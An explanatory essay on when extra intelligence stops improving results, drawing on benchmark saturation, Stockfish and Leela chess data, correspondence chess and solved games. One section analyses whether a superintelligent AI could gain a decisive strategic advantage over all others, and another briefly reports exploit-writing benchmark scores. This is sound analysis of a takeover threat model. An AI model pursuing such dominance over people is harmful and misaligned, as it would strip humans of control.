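# Where returns to greater intelligence saturate in real-world domains

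## What it means for returns to intelligence to saturate

Better reasoning usually brings better results. A stronger chess player wins more games, and a more skilled forecaster makes smaller errors. Returns to intelligence are how much results improve when the reasoning behind them improves. In some domains these returns saturate, meaning that past a certain point a more intelligent player, forecaster or planner does no better than a less intelligent one. Where and why this happens matters to a long-running argument about artificial intelligence, because many forecasts depend on how much more a machine could achieve if it were far more intelligent than any person.

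Tic-tac-toe is about the simplest case of saturation. A careful child can learn to play without mistakes, and two players who make no mistakes always draw. Making one of them far more intelligent would not change the result, because no strategy beats correct defence.

Calling a fair coin gives an equally flat result for a very different reason. Suppose someone calls heads with probability p. The coin lands heads half the time whatever the call, so the chance of a right call is p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½. This chance doesn't depend on p, so a genius and a fool are equally likely to be right, however they choose their calls.

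*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes two ways a task can have little "headroom" above human performance. The task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it can be so hard that it has a "low ceiling", which even a superintelligence could not rise above. Calling a coin toss belongs with the hard tasks, because no one can do much better than guessing.

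Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with as much cognitive ability, computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. They choose such a powerful reasoner because any limit on it also applies to every weaker one. They argue against an assumption that goes back at least to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to a vast enough intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature. Their main counterexample is chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. They also grant that many tasks still have ample room for improvement.

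A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *Superintelligence is not omniscience* conflates two claims, since a superintelligence could fall well short of knowing everything and still far surpass people. The objection is sound. Headroom is the distance between human ability and the upper limit, and proving that the limit is below omniscience doesn't show how far below it people are.

### Information, resources and actions held fixed

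These terms need exact meanings. Write R for the result that a reasoner gets in some domain, on a scale where higher is better. R depends on the reasoner's ability a, on the available information I, on resources M such as money, machines and time, and on the set of actions X that the rules or circumstances allow. Returns to intelligence are the change in R when a rises while I, M and X stay as they are. The ceiling is the highest value that R reaches or approaches for any reasoner at all:

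C(I, M, X) = the maximum of R(a; I, M, X) over every possible a.

Headroom, *C* − *R*, is the distance between present performance and that ceiling. Returns have saturated when further increases in *a* barely change *R*.

Holding three of the four quantities fixed prevents a good deal of confusion. For example, someone who films a real coin in flight and models its spin might well call it correctly more than half the time. The camera raises the ceiling by providing more information, and a less intelligent observer with the same camera and software would also do better.

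Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay about AI that modestly exceeds human ability, gives plainer examples from the workplace. An assembly-line worker can't work faster than the line moves, and the crane limits how much even a skilled operator can do. Past some level of competence, a smarter operator would not increase output, though a faster crane would.

Intelligence and resources can be hard to tell apart when the reasoner is a machine. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave ten problems to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that organises many calls to the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about fifty times as much. First Proof attributed the improvement to extra computing, which makes it mostly a return to resources, though the design of the surrounding system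 presumably helped too.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the questions that a superintelligence could not answer, sorts such barriers by what would remove them. Some questions need the right idea, proof or experimental design, and according to the essay, a superintelligence should be very strong at these. Others need more computing power, better instruments, or data that nobody recorded and that may no longer exist. Questions about what people ought to do can depend on conflicting preferences, which no calculation can settle. Some processes seem to have no shortcut, so the only way to learn how they end is to run them. Only the first kind of question offers returns to intelligence in the strict sense.

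Often nobody can tell beforehand which barrier a question faces. According to the essay, the lack of a known shortcut usually reflects what people have found so far and doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. The same caution applies to ceilings. The coin's ceiling can be proved in one line, but many others are inferred from repeated failure and can be revised.

### Three curves of results against ability

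When results are proportional to ability, each added unit of ability improves them by the same amount. In large projects, returns may grow faster. *Second Thoughts* describes a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as a better plan would and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. More layers of planning multiply the difference further, so a modest difference in skill becomes a large difference in output.

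On a diminishing curve, each further unit of ability adds less than the one before. The standard example is the logarithm, R = k × log a, where raising a from 1 to 10 brings the same gain as raising it from 10 to 100. Second Thoughts suggests that complex, open-ended work may behave this way, because the number of combinations to consider explodes, but concludes that it is too soon to tell. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, since a large enough multiple of ability always brings a further gain, so diminishing returns alone do not show that there is a limit.

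On a flat curve, R stays at C. The coin's curve is flat from the start. The curve for tic-tac-toe climbs steeply from a toddler's ability to that of an attentive eight-year-old, then stays flat.

Intelligence has no natural unit, and this affects the three shapes unequally. Measuring ability by the logarithm of a instead of a itself can turn the diminishing curve into a straight line, but a flat stretch stays flat under any rescaling that keeps the reasoners in the same order. Claims about ceilings are in that respect firmer than claims about diminishing returns, which have no definite meaning until someone fixes a scale.

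The shape of the returns curve also depends on which result is counted. Second Thoughts retells an old puzzle in which two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles per hour until they meet. The problem is to find how far the fly travels. A solver can add up the legs of its flight, 12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 15 miles, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, in which the fly covers 15 miles. If only the answer counts, returns saturate once a solver can get it right by any method, but a solver who spots the shortcut still does better if time counts too.

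### Performance, advantage and exhausted tests

People who call a domain saturated may mean that its results cannot improve, that nobody can increase their lead over a rival, or that a particular test can no longer distinguish between contestants. Any of these conditions can hold without the others.

Absolute performance is the quality of a result by the domain's own measure, such as the size of a forecast error or the number of theorems proved. Advantage is how that performance compares with someone else's. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, contrasts Go with mathematics. Go is a contest between people, so professionals can keep competing with each other no matter how strong the machines become. Mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. If every Go player improves equally, the standings do not change, but if every mathematician improves equally, they prove more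 theorems.

Chess players express advantage as an Elo difference, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the rating system. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's, the average score to expect per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When the rating gap D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76 per game. Over a hundred games, that same gap could produce 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses, since both total 76 points.

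An Elo difference doesn't measure how close either player is to perfect play. Two players who always draw score ½ each, which the formula converts to an Elo difference of zero, and two bad players who trade wins evenly get the same result. This matters in chess, where the best engines draw most of their games with each other from roughly equal positions. Returns that have saturated against one opponent also may not have saturated against another. In tic-tac-toe, a draw is the best possible result against a flawless opponent, but a player with some insight into children can steer a game against a child towards positions where the child is likely to blunder.

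Finally, a test can run out of unanswered questions even when its subject has not. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 problems, two of them public, each of which a model answers by submitting a short program that returns the solution. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), says that the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and that Epoch AI warned that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

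The test took fourteen months to saturate. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the private problems, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. That score corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. A later model could be far better at mathematics and still solve at most one more problem on the test.

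The same model still had many mathematical problems left to solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. An early version of Astra settled 2 of the 68, and four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the test, stress the value of fixing the list in advance, because companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate from announcements.

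The figure of 2 out of 68 probably understates what Astra could do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof that grew to 1.2 million lines of code. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, the model solved 5 of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Each of those solutions shows that there was still room for improvement in September, when Tier 4 could no longer measure any. djbinder reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

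Computer security offers a second example. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, partly out of concern that the older ones had appeared in the models' training data. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The two models had looked fairly close on the old test, but on the new one Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol, and both were far below the maximum.

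### Why ceilings matter to a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one party to completely dominate all others. The party might be a state, a company or an AI system, and the lead might be in technology, weapons, wealth or influence.

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could gain a decisive lead depends on extra intelligence continuing to bring extra advantage. A ceiling on performance limits that advantage. If two parties have the same information, resources and available actions, the highest possible score is C, and the weaker party scores R, then the stronger party's lead cannot exceed C − R. In tic-tac-toe against a competent adult, that limit is zero.

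However, rivals seldom have the same information and resources, and a party that uses its intelligence to acquire better sensors or more factories has a higher ceiling than the others. It also doesn't need a lead in every domain if one with ample headroom is enough to settle the contest. Everyday experience is a poor guide to how much headroom there is. Another LessWrong reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that clever people often fail to get whatever they want from others because people of similar intelligence would stop them. Evenly matched rivals would restrain each other in this way even if the ceiling were very high.

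## Why the best chess engines draw with each other

Chess, unlike tic-tac-toe, has far too many positions for anyone to work out completely, but games between the best chess programs, or "engines", now usually end in a draw, as tic-tac-toe does when both sides play well. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, has won every season of the main engine championship since 2020. According to the Stockfish project's documentation, top engines now draw close to 100% of their games against engines of similar strength from the starting position or any other balanced opening. The rate is highest with long thinking times and powerful hardware.

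### A margin for error

Chess is a finite game without chance or hidden information, so from the starting position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Nobody has proved which is true, but most experts expect a draw, and top-level results are consistent with this.

If the starting position is a draw, a player can make small errors and still have a drawn position, though a less comfortable one. Stockfish's evaluations give a rough idea of how large these errors can be. Engines score a position in pawns, and Stockfish now sets its scale so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent in games with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. At 0.0, nearly every game ends in a draw. A side can therefore fall most of a pawn behind and still have a good chance of drawing.

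Players of different skill can still draw every game, because a small advantage isn't enough to win. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a side wins if its advantage reaches 1.0 and draws if its advantage is smaller. Player A gives away 0.1 over a game and player B gives away 0.4. From a balanced opening, A finishes 0.3 ahead with either colour, so both games are draws, although B's errors were four times as large. A flawless player would finish 0.4 ahead of B and would also draw. If B gave away 1.5 instead, A would win every game. In real chess, the threshold between a draw and a win is less exact, but the same principle applies.

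Elo differences shrink accordingly. If a player never loses and wins a share w of the games, the expected score is w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2. Putting this into the Elo formula gives

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀((1 + w)/(1 − w)).

Winning one game in five and drawing the rest gives an Elo difference of 70. If 98% of games are draws, even a player who wins all the others is only 7 points ahead. The Stockfish documentation has a similar example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner was clearly stronger, but their score of 58.5% is worth only about 60 points.

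### Correspondence chess with engines

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, and they have days for each move. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), by a correspondence grandmaster, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments.

The draw rate in correspondence chess was once much lower. Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with only two more wins than losses. Edwards (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his wins came from a clerical error.

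According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and ended with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Ten people share the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. By late August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, and every one was a draw, according to Tani (2026) in the following year's report.

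Fifteen players who all meet once play 105 games, so players in the two finals had together finished about 183 games themselves, all of them draws. If each game had even a 1.6% chance of a win, that many draws in a row would happen only about one time in twenty.

In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards gives several reasons for the draws. Everyone at this level has fast computers and knows how to use them, most players have dropped their weaker openings, and those who fall behind know how to defend. He also blames Russia's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful hardware. That is plausible, since more hardware makes an engine stronger, but three of the ten players who share the 33rd world title are Russian, and any hardware disadvantage did not stop them from drawing every game they played out in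 the final.

These players all consult much the same few engines, so their draws are weaker evidence about chess itself. If every engine misses the same winning plan, neither player will find it.

### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

Comparing two versions of the same engine is cleaner. Stockfish's published test data include matches between version 14, from 2021, and version 17, from 2024. When both have the same time to calculate, the difference in their results is a return to intelligence in the strict sense.

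Each match consisted of 35,840 pairs of games. In a pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours, so neither benefits from an opening that favours White. A pair ends 2–0, 1½–½ or 1–1. The testers used one set of balanced openings and one of biased openings. They ran each set at two speeds, giving each engine either ten seconds or one minute per game, plus a small amount of time for every move.

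| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, equal time | Balanced, 10 seconds | Balanced, 1 minute | Biased, 10 seconds | Biased, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo difference | 108 | 72 | 165 | 164 |
| Tied pairs | 45% | 62% | 18% | 15% |
| Pairs won for each pair lost | 31 | 103 | 65 | 156 |
| Normalised game pair Elo | 155 | 205 | 185 | 221 |

When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from balanced openings, giving both engines six times as much thinking time cut the Elo difference by a third. The difference shrank because more game pairs were tied, not because the older engine was catching up. Stockfish 17 won 13,475 pairs at the slower speed, down from 19,151 at the faster one, while Stockfish 14 won 131, down from 616. Stockfish 17's share of the pairs that had a winner therefore rose from 97% to 99%.

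Stockfish's developers therefore use a second measure, normalised game pair Elo, which leaves out the ties:

100 × log₁₀((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½)).

In the one-minute games from balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 1,196 pairs by 2–0 and 12,279 by 1½–½, and lost 131 pairs, all by ½–1½. The fraction is (2,392 + 12,279)/131, or about 112, which gives a measure of 205. By this measure, extra time widened the gap with both sets of openings, and the results depend far less on the choice of openings.

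A gap in skill can also be expressed as a handicap in time. The testers gave Stockfish 14 four, six and eight times as long as its opponent. In the ten-second games, it matched its opponent at about six times. In the one-minute games, it was still behind at eight times, from both sets of openings. The developers put the break-even point there at 16 times, which extrapolates beyond the handicaps tested. This seems reasonable, because its deficit in normalised game pair Elo fell from about 100 at four times to about 50 at eight times, so one more doubling should bring it close to zero.

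Part of the rise from 6 to 16 occurs because extra time helps less in slower games. In games from biased openings, increasing the time from four to eight times as long moved the normalised measure by 57 points at the faster speed and by 48 at the slower one. The rest of the rise is a real gain for the newer engine, whose lead at equal time grew from 185 to 221. So the gap in results from balanced openings narrowed even as the gap in skill widened.

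An older set of Stockfish tests suggests that balanced openings began to reduce the measured gains between versions only once the engines had become accurate. Versions 7 to 15 played each other at five seconds a game. Version 8 was stronger than version 7 by 96 Elo from biased openings and 97 from balanced ones, because the early versions made errors large enough to lose from any opening. Version 15 was stronger than version 14 by 74 Elo from biased openings but only 50 from balanced ones.

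Extra hardware also makes less difference when the engines have more time to think. In other tests, Stockfish running on eight processor threads beat Stockfish on one thread by 327 Elo in ten-second games and by 179 in one-minute games, while the share of draws rose from 25% to 52%.

### Restoring wins with biased openings

The invented players A and B can show why biased openings work. Suppose White starts with an advantage of 0.9 and needs 1.0 to win. When A has White, B's errors add 0.4 and A's own subtract 0.1, so White finishes at 1.2 and wins. When B has White, the advantage ends at 0.6 and A holds the draw. A therefore wins the pair 1½–½, with the same small edge in accuracy that produced only draws from a balanced opening. The bias has to be about right, however, because with a starting advantage of 2.0, White wins both games and the pair is tied again.

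In the superfinal of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the two best engines of a season play 100 games from openings chosen for them. The blog My TCEC Experience (2023) describes how Jeroen Noomen picked the openings for the 25th season, leaving the engines almost no choice, and how each opening was played twice with colours reversed.

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* shows that draws have become less common in the superfinals Stockfish has won. Their share was 81% in two superfinals of 2019 and 78% in season 20, which ended in early 2021. It was down to 50% by season 25, in 2023, and 47% in season 27, which ended in January 2025. It then fell to 43%, and to 36% in the 2026 superfinal. Stockfish played Leela Chess Zero in both season 20 and season 27, and both engines had improved in between. Improvement alone should have produced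 more draws, so the openings are the likely reason for the decline.

More than half of the decisive games in Season 27 reflected only White's head start from the opening. Stockfish won 35 games and Leela won 18. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), White won both games in 14 of the 50 pairs, so 28 of the 53 decisive games cancelled out. Of the other 36 pairs, Stockfish won 21, Leela won 4, and 11 had two draws. The openings were therefore useful mainly because they produced 25 pairs with a winner.

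My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) records two openings that Stockfish and Leela each played once with each colour. In a line of the Old Benoni, Stockfish won as White and drew as Black, so it came out ahead. In a line of the French Defence, White won both games, so the engines tied. Leela also lost game 43 on time in a drawn position, probably because of a fault in how it managed its clock. Such accidents, like a clerical error or a death in a correspondence final, affect the standings more when skill decides fewer games.

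In 2026 the Stockfish project announced that Stockfish 18 was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 then gained up to 44 Elo over version 18 and won more than three pairs for each one it lost. These Elo gains depend partly on how many pairs are tied, so they are not fixed properties of the engines. Suppose one engine wins four pairs for each one it loses, and every decided pair ends 1½–½. Its lead is about 52 Elo if half of all pairs are tied, but only about 10 if 90% are.

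Newer versions of Stockfish are better at chess than older ones. They are more likely to win when a win is barely available, and more likely to draw when defending a difficult position. But from an ordinary opening with plenty of time, a strong opponent would draw nearly every game against either an old or a new version. People who use Stockfish to analyse games still benefit from the newer versions' better evaluations.

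Biased openings make a match more sensitive to differences in strength, but they do not remove the ceiling. With perfect play, every starting position is either a win for one side or a draw. If two perfect players played each position twice, swapping sides, they would win one game each from a winning position and draw both games from a drawn one, so every pair of games would be tied. As engines improve, only openings increasingly close to the boundary between a draw and a win can reveal differences in strength.

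Correspondence players have started to use openings like TCEC's. In a forum thread begun by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, other members discuss an ICCF trial event with such openings. Harvey Williamson, one of the event's players, was pleased to be in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws.

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, proposes changing the scoring instead. A win earns five points. In a draw, the side with more material at the end gets three points and the other gets one, or each side gets two if material is equal. Nickel organised a test of the system as a tiebreaker, with 13 strong players and 78 games starting on 15 November 2025, and warned that the first results would take months. One reader objected that the side with less material sometimes stands better, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar replied to readers that White would have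 good reason to avoid lifeless openings, because an equal draw would count as a success for Black.

His system would create headroom by counting more kinds of result. It might not measure the same skill as ordinary chess, since a player who hoards pawns to score 3–1 is aiming for something other than checkmate.

### How far the engines are from perfect play

Nobody can directly measure how far the best chess engines are from perfect play, because there is no perfect player to test them against. The exception is positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programmers have computed the correct result of every such position and stored the results in "tablebases". An engine that can consult these plays such endings perfectly.

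Stockfish's developers measured how much access to tablebases for up to six pieces helped the engine in ten-second games. It added 14.5 Elo to version 6 but only 2.7 to version 15, with an uncertainty of 1.4 either way. Perfect knowledge of these endings therefore barely improved version 15's results. This is the firmest evidence of saturation in chess, but it covers only the simplest positions.

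Further from the end of the game, engines still make clear mistakes. Stockfish skips most of the available moves so that it can look far ahead. At a depth of 50 half-moves, it considers about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. According to the Stockfish documentation, this means the engine can miss a short forced checkmate that a plain search through every move would have found sooner.

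Engines also have trouble with fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the other side cannot break down even with much more material. They tend to count the material and so wrongly predict a win. In the superfinal of season 27, two games ended with a rook holding a fortress against a queen, and in one of them Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for a while. Its developers report that Stockfish 18 judges fortresses and stalemates much better than earlier versions.

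Leela lost several games in that match by making the opposite mistake, taking a lost position for a safe one. My TCEC Experience describes game 84, in which Leela had what looked like a fortress, with a bishop on the long diagonal keeping out White's king and pawns. Leela's evaluation dropped close to zero. Stockfish moved its king and rooks around until it drove the bishop off the diagonal on move 74, and then it won. In game 94, Stockfish had calculated a forced win by move 64, with eight pieces left on the board, one more than the tablebases cover. Leela's evaluation began to change only on move 71.

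People have also found winning chances that engines missed. Edwards gives a game in which the engines of the time preferred a line that wins a pawn but leads to a drawn ending with queens and bishops, because the defender can block the dark squares. He played a different move, reached an ending with rooks and bishops, and won. He says that such chances largely vanished with the arrival of engines based on neural networks, and that patient manoeuvring in locked positions may be the main remaining hope. He tried it in the world final against Sergey Osipov, where he took 37 moves to lure one black pawn two squares forward from its original position. He believed he could force it a step further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a player to claim a draw. He chose another plan, and the game was still drawn. If he was right, the fifty-move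 rule limited what he could achieve in that position, rather than anyone's playing ability.

Today's engines are not perfect, but it is unclear how often their errors turn a draw into a loss, or whether any opponent could provoke such errors at will. Stockfish 17 scored 60% against Stockfish 14 from balanced openings at one minute a side, so the highest possible score against Stockfish 14 under those conditions is at least 60%. Before that match, someone who saw Stockfish 14 repeatedly draw with its equals might have put that maximum close to 50%.

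Even a perfect player might score less than that. Perfect play usually means only never turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. When several moves keep the draw, a perfect player has no reason to prefer the one that is hardest to answer. Beating a fallible engine as often as possible also requires knowing where that engine goes wrong. No one knows how often a player with that knowledge could beat the latest Stockfish. Correspondence results suggest it would rarely win if Stockfish had days to think, but correspondence opponents who use the same engines would also share those engines' blind spots.

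### Why the ceiling does not protect people

A human who plays Stockfish without an engine's help can still expect to lose. How well an engine can score depends on its opponent's errors, and people make errors far larger than those that still allow a draw. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with modern engines, he found serious mistakes in nearly all of them, though he had been among the best in the world and had days for each move.

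According to the Stockfish documentation, it is almost impossible to place the engine on the human rating scale, because a person would first have to score at least a handful of draws and wins against it. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 800 points below an opponent will score about one point in a hundred games. Beyond that gap, the results hardly change as the engine improves, since it already wins almost every game. Returns also saturate against humans, but at a score near 100% instead of 50%. A large enough head start in material can give the human a fairer game.

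According to its developers, Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on an old or cheap computer, so extra hardware does not explain why people fail to hold a draw against it. Correspondence players do hold the draw against opponents with the best engines, because they use engines too. A player who lost access to engines in the middle of a world final would probably start to lose, even with the same rules, position and days to think.

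## How handicaps, chance and hidden information change a game's ceiling

Strong chess engines can draw nearly every game because the rules of chess and an equal start leave them a margin for error. In other games, greater skill can help more or less, depending on the game's size, its scoring, whether the players start equal, and how much luck or hidden information affects the result.

### What a perfect player gains in a solved game

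Programmers have worked out the exact ceiling for a few games. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, but no way of achieving it. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this result for each side and that a computer can follow in a reasonable time. A strong solution gives the correct result from every position that could arise, as the chess tablebases do for endings with up to seven pieces.

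A group led by Jonathan Schaeffer weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that it is a draw, according to the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015). Takizawa found that Othello, a far larger game with about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw, as human experts had predicted. Takizawa estimated the outcome of every position that can arise after ten moves, then chose a set of them that would settle the whole game if the estimates were right. After a similar selection among positions 14 moves later, a supercomputer solved the chosen positions outright with a modified version of the Othello engine Edax. Whenever an answer differed from its estimate, Takizawa repeated the selection, until no positions were left to check. The search covered only a small part of the game because one good reply refutes a move, and the program can then ignore the other replies.

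A player who follows either solution never loses, but can't win unless the opponent makes a mistake. How often that happens depends partly on which drawing move the perfect player chooses, so ordinary perfect play is not the ceiling on results against fallible opponents. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for an old board game in which players capture pieces by forming rows of three. The program already had the correct result of every position, so its designers ranked the draws. It now chooses draws in which best play would leave it with, for example, six pieces against three. Once it reached a position leading to that ending, its opponents almost always made a mistake on the way there and lost.

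### Chess with missing pieces

A much stronger chess player can make a game more even by starting without a piece, which is called giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a blogger who plays at roughly 1100 Elo, used odds to find out how much material a huge gap in skill is worth. The opponent was Stockfish 14 at full strength. With the engine's queen missing, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two bishops missing, they split the first four games evenly. With a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one. With a knight missing, the games were hopeless for titotal.

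titotal's method was to play safe and exchange pieces. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, the human at queen odds starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If the players exchange all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces with which to set traps. An extra rook is harder to use, because it usually stays in its corner until late in the game. Until then, the human is in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

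The experiment shows that superhuman skill doesn't always make up for a missing queen. It is weaker evidence about how large a handicap an engine could overcome, because Stockfish is not designed for positions it ought to lose. The Leela Chess Zero project has since developed versions of its engine, Leela, that are designed for such positions.

In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version of Leela Chess Zero that started without one of its knights, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, faced a version with a neural network trained for odds games. He won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Both matches were played at fast speeds.

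Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, provides a cleaner comparison because he played many games against several of these bots at a single speed, ten minutes per side plus three seconds a move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reports the results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024). Benjamin scored 94% when Leela played without its queen and 28% when it played without a rook, or 43% if he also had the first move. When it played without a knight, he won one game, drew 14 and lost 62, a score of about 10%.

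Benjamin then played eight games at knight odds with an hour per side plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played almost instantly. He won two, drew five and lost one. About seven times as much thinking time had raised his score from 10% to 56%, though eight games is a small sample.

The bots improved again in February 2025. That April, Kaufman told M ANSARI, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, that grandmasters from the world's top 50 had played about 180 blitz games at knight odds without winning any. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, then won the first of his 16 games, but drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). With an extra rook, he did better but still lost 9½ to 4½ (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew a match at queen odds, played at bullet speed, which is faster than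 blitz.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the largest test at slow speed. Players rated from 1900 to 2463 competed for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. In 31 games at rook odds, where Leela started without one of its rooks, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The winners simplified into endings where their extra material decided the game.

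The table shows roughly what rating a human needs to break even with the recent bots, using ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Leela's handicap | Blitz (about 3 minutes per side) | Classical (90 minutes per side) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | above the top grandmasters | 2600 |
| Rook | 2900 | 2320 to 2400 |
| Queen in return for a knight | 2580 | – |
| Queen | nearly 2400 | – |

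When Leela plays without a rook, switching from classical chess to blitz lets it break even with players rated about 600 points higher. By the usual estimate, humans play roughly 500 points worse in blitz even without a handicap, so a material handicap seems to make time slightly more important. The classical figures are less certain, because many of the players in Jerusalem were juniors who were probably better than their ratings, and the figure for knight odds is largely Kaufman's judgement.

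Even one extra second per move can help a human against an engine playing at a handicap. In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave a queen in return for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them played with three minutes per side and no time added per move. The organisers then added one second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so a winner typically gained over a minute. Leela's performance dropped by more than 100 points, and Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. No other grandmaster came close to breaking even.

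The value of a piece also depends on how good both players are. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a player rated 2400 can start without a knight against one rated 1800 and have an even game. The same handicap evens a game between players rated 1800 and 1400, or 1100 and 900. The rating gap that offsets a knight therefore falls from 600 points to 200 as the players get weaker, and Kaufman puts it at perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one more hardly matters. Between perfect players, an extra knight would almost certainly decide every game, and no further skill could make up for it.

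### Why it can be a mistake to assume perfect replies

A standard engine picks the move that leads to the best result if the opponent replies perfectly. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so this rule gives it little reason to prefer one move to another. It may well exchange pieces, which makes the game easier for the human. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman discusses a position where Black could either give up a rook or allow a hidden checkmate. He preferred to risk the checkmate because giving up the rook was like resigning, while even a grandmaster might have missed the mating combination.

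Developers built this kind of judgement into the odds bots by training a network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela then tends to avoid exchanges, even when it has to retreat, and to choose pawn structures that people have little experience with. Kaufman thinks avoiding exchanges is sound against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

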